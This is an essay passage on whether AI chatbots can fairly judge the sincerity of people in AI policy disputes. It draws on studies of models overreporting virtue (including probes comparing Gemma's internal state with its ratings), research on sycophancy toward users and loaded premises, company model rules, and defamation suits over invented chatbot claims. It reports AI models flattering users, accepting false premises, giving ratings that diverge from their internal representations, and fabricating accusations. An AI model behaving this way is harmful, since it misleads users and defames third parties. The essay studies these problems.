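No comparable collection has become public for the main safety groups or for the groups that oppose regulation. The closest equivalents are the record of the 2013 discussion between Amodei and Yudkowsky and the sample wording that Build American AI gave to influencers, and neither shows much about what a whole group privately believed.

The record differs largely because of who got sued. Musk had a grievance against OpenAI and the money to pursue it, and nobody has forced MIRI or Andreessen Horowitz to open its files in the same way. If nobody has searched a group's papers, a lack of damaging revelations is about equally likely whether or not the group is sincere, so it should not change how suspicious an observer is.

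A thorough search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion somewhat. Suppose such a search would turn up a plain admission in 40 per cent of insincere groups and an apparent admission in 2 per cent of sincere groups. Finding nothing should then lower a 20 per cent suspicion of insincerity to 13 per cent. It would fall no further because most insincere groups in this example never write the admission down, and those that expect a lawsuit have the most reason to be careful.

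## AI systems as judges of motive

People who can't see a company's private papers can still ask a chatbot whether the company's executives mean what they say. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer confidently in seconds even when the evidence is thin. Researchers have started to compare how models and people explain the same conduct, and to test how much a model's judgement of a quarrel depends on who describes it.

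### Why Dr Bauer reported a colleague

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents use a scale from 1 to 6 to rate twelve possible reasons for his choice, with three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or humiliate someone.

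The human ratings came from samples of 125 and 742 people in earlier research. Wu and Shi had models answer the same questions in the role of 200 invented respondents per version, each with an age, gender and student status. They used Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model whose internal workings researchers can examine, and four of Anthropic's Claude models.

When Bauer reported the fraud, all five models rated him as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Gemma rated his concern for others about a point higher and his self-interest about a point lower. The Claude models varied more, rating his self-interest between 0.10 and 1.46 points lower than people did. Gemma still agreed with people that hostility was most likely when he went to the press.

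When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. If models generally rate people who speak up favorably, they might favor some parties in AI policy disputes even if no one intended it. For example, they might judge an employee who resigns from an AI company and warns the public more favorably than an investor who opposes a safety bill, because the employee looks much more like a whistleblower. This is a guess, since Wu and Shi tested only stories about ordinary workplace misconduct.

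The gap was larger when respondents had to suggest motives themselves. In the earlier research, 201 people read about an insurance employee whose colleagues misled customers, and explained the employee's conduct in their own words. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it finish the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Depending on the version, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers named a hostile motive, such as revenge, compared with 0 to 1 per cent of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. With an equally long sentence about Stephan moving an armchair instead, it was 7 per cent or less.

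A grudge is relevant to why someone reports a colleague, but people with grudges also report real misconduct for good reasons. Wu and Shi didn't show the grudge sentence to any human respondents, so people might have reacted just as strongly. Still, the result suggests that a user could easily get a hostile explanation from a chatbot. Someone asking about Dario Amodei's warnings might get one just by mentioning that he left OpenAI on bad terms.

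### What Gemma registered and what it reported

A model might give few hostile explanations because it detects little hostility in the story. It might also detect the hostility but leave it out of the answer, perhaps because its training discouraged unpleasant remarks about people. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal state to find out which explanation was right.

As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the network to the next. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to detect some property of the text from those numbers. Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They trained one probe per motive on these texts, and then applied the probes to the Bauer story at the point where Gemma was about to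 give its rating. To make the probe's reading comparable with the rating, they converted both to the same scale:

score = (reading − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

A score of 1 therefore matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of a wish to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest.

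| Motive | Told the clinic: internal score | Told the clinic: rating score | Told the authorities: internal score | Told the authorities: rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the internal scores and the ratings differed by no more than the margin of error, so there doesn't seem to have been an internal suspicion missing from the ratings. The probe could detect hostility in a story, since the internal score for the wish to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the text stated that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. For duty and concern for others, however, the ratings were far above the internal scores. Gemma even rated Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people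 in texts that explicitly stated duty as the motive.

Wu and Shi conclude that the malice missing from Gemma's report was also missing from its internal state, while the extra virtue appeared only in the report. The first conclusion is less secure. Both gaps for the wish to harm (0.12 and 0.15) point towards concealment, so Gemma may have held back a little. A probe also finds only what a simple formula can detect. Outside researchers can't examine the Claude models in this way, so the same pattern of ratings could have a different cause there.

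These experiments compare models' answers with people's, but they can't show which are accurate, because Bauer is fictional and has no motives beyond what a reader imagines. Human respondents tend to overestimate self-interest, so the models' lower ratings could be closer to the truth about real whistleblowers. To measure accuracy, researchers would need cases in which someone's motives became known later, preferably after the model's training ended. Otherwise, a model asked about the tobacco companies could repeat what the court found. The way researchers ask matters too. In Amram (2026), *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, models asked directly about a hidden intention behind AI-written answers missed signals that a statistical method detected in the same text.

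### One side of a quarrel

A user who asks a chatbot about an opponent's motives often supplies the only account of what the opponent did. Researchers have studied a similar situation in personal quarrels to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51 per cent of the time on average. The forum users had also read only the writer's side, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference.

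A chatbot's approval is therefore weak evidence that the user behaved well. Suppose a model approves of 51 per cent of users who are at fault and 90 per cent of users who aren't (the second figure is invented). Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which raises the probability that a user is in the right from 50 per cent to 64 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more. In another experiment, whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to these judgements, but the effects of sycophancy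 were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. An earlier version of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which someone needs in order to judge an opponent fairly.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described 1,000 conflicts to models twice, once from each party's point of view, and asked for a one-word verdict on the narrator. Forum users had blamed one of the two parties, so a model that cleared both was usually contradicting itself. DeepSeek's model cleared both in 82.3 per cent of conflicts through its programming interface, which is how most such studies test models, and in 43.0 per cent in the consumer version. ChatGPT showed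 the opposite pattern, clearing both 24.2 percentage points more often in the consumer version.

If this carries over to politics, a safety advocate and an accelerationist could each describe the same Senate hearing to the same chatbot and come away more convinced that the other had behaved badly. Public disputes may be less vulnerable, because a chatbot can look up what happened. But a user can also build the accusation into the question, as in "Why is Anthropic pretending to be afraid of AI?" *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models accepted the assumptions in people's requests for advice in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent of human replies.

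Some measures of sycophancy are too broad because they also count politeness against a model. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite human comments from the same forum to acknowledge the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments received much higher sycophancy scores. This criticism applies to measures of warmth and indirect wording, and much less to Klem and Peters's test of verdicts from both sides.

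Part of the problem may be that models adjust their verdicts to the person asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models judged the same actions differently when replying to the user than when evaluating those actions independently. Isley and colleagues had some success with a remedy in which the model first gave an independent judgement and then wrote a considerate reply that kept to it. A chatbot could do the same with a user's theory about an opponent, by assessing the evidence before it considers what the user hopes to hear.

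### Rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's summary of an early 2025 version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes a section headed "Seek the truth together", which tells models to avoid pushing an agenda, to be objective by default and to give critical feedback. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, lists some of that version's rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Users can override the objectivity rule, so a user can ask ChatGPT for a one-sided essay on why Anthropic's warnings are a ploy, and anyone who later sees the essay online may mistake it for the model's assessment.

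According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for loaded questions, such as why Anthropic is pretending to be afraid. A good answer to that question has to begin by pointing out that nobody has shown that Anthropic is pretending.

OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions instead of deciding for themselves what is good for society. Otherwise, it argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to judging sincerity. If ChatGPT regularly told users which politicians and executives were arguing in bad faith, OpenAI would have a great deal of influence over those people's reputations.

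Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people with very different politics. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally to keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to itself, but adds that this doesn't excuse false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths. It also tells Claude to be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and policy positions as about anyone else's.

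Both companies' rules leave the model to make the difficult decision of whether a question about motive is still open. The tobacco companies kept denying that they had deceived anyone long after the documents showed that they had. A model that treated every disputed charge as an open question would give their denials too much weight, while one that was quick to consider a charge settled would judge people guilty of bad faith on weak evidence.

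Publishing a rule also doesn't show that a model follows it. In October 2025 OpenAI released its own test of political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article about the test, reports that it checked whether models express political opinions of their own, amplify a user's emotional language or cover only one side. One criticism in the article is that OpenAI never defined bias. The following month Anthropic published a test that sends models matched requests from opposing political viewpoints and compares the replies. A model could do well on both tests and still be harsher about one AI company's motives than another's. A researcher could check for this by sending a model matched accusations, such as that Anthropic warns about AI for money and that Andreessen Horowitz dismisses the warnings for money, and comparing how much evidence the model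 requires for each.

### Defamation by chatbot

Chatbots sometimes invent the facts behind an accusation. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it produced a false summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. The judge noted that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and that the journalist had quickly established that the story was false. The judge also concluded that Walters had not shown negligence, actual malice or any damage.

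The actual malice test is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on whether someone knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before ChatGPT produced it, so nobody there could have doubted it. A company has a weaker defense if it lets its chatbot repeat a false statement after the victim complains.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI-written search summary stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The company said that customers had cancelled contracts as a result, a kind of loss that Walters couldn't show. The same year, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political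 bias in its AI as part of the agreement. His lawsuit therefore gave a person with strong political views some influence over a chatbot.

All of these accusations were about events, so the victims could prove them false. An accusation about motive is harder to disprove, and American law generally protects opinions that nobody can prove true or false. But in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a speaker can't avoid liability just by putting "in my opinion" before a statement that implies false facts. If a chatbot described Anthropic's finances accurately and then called the company's warnings self-serving, the accusation would probably count as opinion, but an invented memo in which Amodei admitted it would be a false statement of fact. Defamation law therefore gives people more protection against made-up evidence than against unfair conclusions from real evidence.

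Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to make chatbots less informative. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped to expose a bribery scandal at a company that printed banknotes. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the guilty. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to give his name. This stopped it from repeating the false claim, but also from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower.

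### Whether chatbots should judge motives at all

A common objection to using AI systems as judges of motive is that a popular chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Columnists who accuse people of bad faith make different mistakes, and readers can compare them. In Klem and Peters's study, the consumer chatbots gave the same result on all three attempts for 91.4 per cent of the conflicts told from both sides. A million such answers would be hardly better evidence than one, but a user whose friends get the same verdict may take that as confirmation.

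A chatbot should require more certainty than a newspaper before accusing someone of bad faith, because its conversations are private. A politician accused in a newspaper column can read it and reply. If a chatbot tells thousands of people in separate conversations that she is lying about her reasons for opposing a bill, she may never find out. This makes a false charge more harmful without making a true one more useful. A large audience doesn't by itself justify a higher standard, because it increases the harm of a missed charge as well as that of a false one.

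Chatbots also can't investigate much. They can search published material but not private papers, and they don't normally call the accused for comment as a reporter would.

The companies that make chatbots are parties to these disputes. OpenAI's president is a large donor to Leading the Future, while Anthropic has funded a rival group. Training can change how suspicious a model is. Wu and Shi raised Gemma's ratings of Bauer's hostility to the human level by directly altering the model's internal numbers, although the same change also raised its ratings of his self-interest and his concern for others. A company has more precise methods, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had used them to protect itself. Users should discount what Claude tells them about Anthropic's sincerity, or ChatGPT about OpenAI's, as they would a company's report on its own product. Asking a competitor's chatbot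 helps a little, but the competitor also has an interest in the answer.

Refusing to discuss motives also harms people. If a student asks whether tobacco companies sincerely doubted that smoking was dangerous, a chatbot misinforms her by saying that nobody can know what others believe, because a court has ruled on the question. Giving the companies' denials and the judge's findings equal space would be almost as bad. A rule against discussing motives would protect deceivers even when there is proof of their deception.

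A chatbot is also well suited to some of the work that a fair accusation requires. Checking a charge of motte-and-bailey, for example, may mean reading years of newsletters and testimony. Few voters will do that, but a model can do it quickly, though it needs to give dates and links so that people can check the quotations. It can do this without deciding whether the speaker is sincere.

The objections are strongest when an AI system gives only a verdict on what somebody privately believes. They are much weaker when it reports what a court or parliamentary committee found and on what evidence, because that body has already investigated and heard the accused. Most questions about motives in AI policy fall between these cases, because there is plenty of evidence but nobody has ruled on it.

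### Two questions about sincerity

Suppose one user asks a chatbot, "Is Anthropic's call to slow AI a ploy?" and another asks, "Do the funders of Leading the Future believe what they say?" Only the first question contains an accusation, so a chatbot that accepts its users' framing will start out more suspicious of Anthropic than of the funders. Swapping the wording would reverse the bias. In both cases, the chatbot should address what these people believe and how anyone could tell.

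The chatbot could refuse to answer, saying that it can't read minds. This would be unfair to nobody, but the first user wouldn't learn that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence years before Anthropic existed, and the second wouldn't learn that Leading the Future's main donors are public record. Both might then rely on whatever they last saw on social media. If the chatbot refused only one of them, it would also be taking a side.

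An AI system asked whether Anthropic's position is a ploy could give a verdict. Saying that it is a ploy would require evidence about private beliefs that no outsider has. Saying that Anthropic is sincere sounds kinder, but it also attributes a motive and needs evidence, as does an assurance that investors in AI sincerely want what is best for start-ups. Gemma's ratings of Dr Bauer suggest that models may be too quick to credit people with good motives.

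A better answer would give the documented facts, the explanations that fit them and the evidence that could distinguish between those explanations. The table shows what such an answer might contain.

| | Anthropic's call to slow AI | The funders of Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that give reason for suspicion | It sells AI and had a lead that a slowdown could preserve | They have large stakes in AI, and the network's ads campaign on other subjects |
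| Facts that count the other way | Amodei took the danger seriously before he had a company, and many researchers without one see some risk | They gave openly, and many researchers expect AI to do more good than harm |
| Explanations that fit | Real fear, real fear plus a convenient belief that Anthropic should lead, or a commercial plan | Real belief that strict rules do harm, a belief that their investments encouraged, or denial of risks they privately accept |
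| What would help to decide | Messages recommending the call for its effect on competitors, or Anthropic's response to a safety rule that helped its rivals | Messages admitting to dangers that they dismiss in public, or their response to a light rule that cost them money |

The chatbot shouldn't present the explanations as equally likely when the evidence favors some of them. It can tell the first user that the record counts against the idea that Anthropic's leaders invented the danger, but doesn't show how far their commercial interests have shaped their view of what to do about it. It can tell the second that the network's ads are little evidence of what the donors believe. The two answers can reach different conclusions as long as they apply the same standard. If the chatbot counts a donor's shares against him, it also has to count Anthropic's revenue against Anthropic.

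Users can test whether a chatbot's judgment of motive depends on who is involved by giving it the same facts with the names exchanged. It fails the test if it describes a large political donation as self-interested when the donor is Andreessen Horowitz but as principled when the donor is Anthropic. The test isn't perfect, because the chatbot may recognise the real events and correct the names.

Some users will find the longer answer evasive, especially if they wanted to hear that their opponents are frauds. Isley and colleagues' experiment suggests that tone can help. Its 200 participants compared replies that told someone he was in the wrong, and preferred those that also acknowledged his point of view, even when they agreed that he was. A chatbot could tell the first user that Anthropic's commercial interests are a good reason to ask the question, and then explain why they aren't enough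 to answer it.
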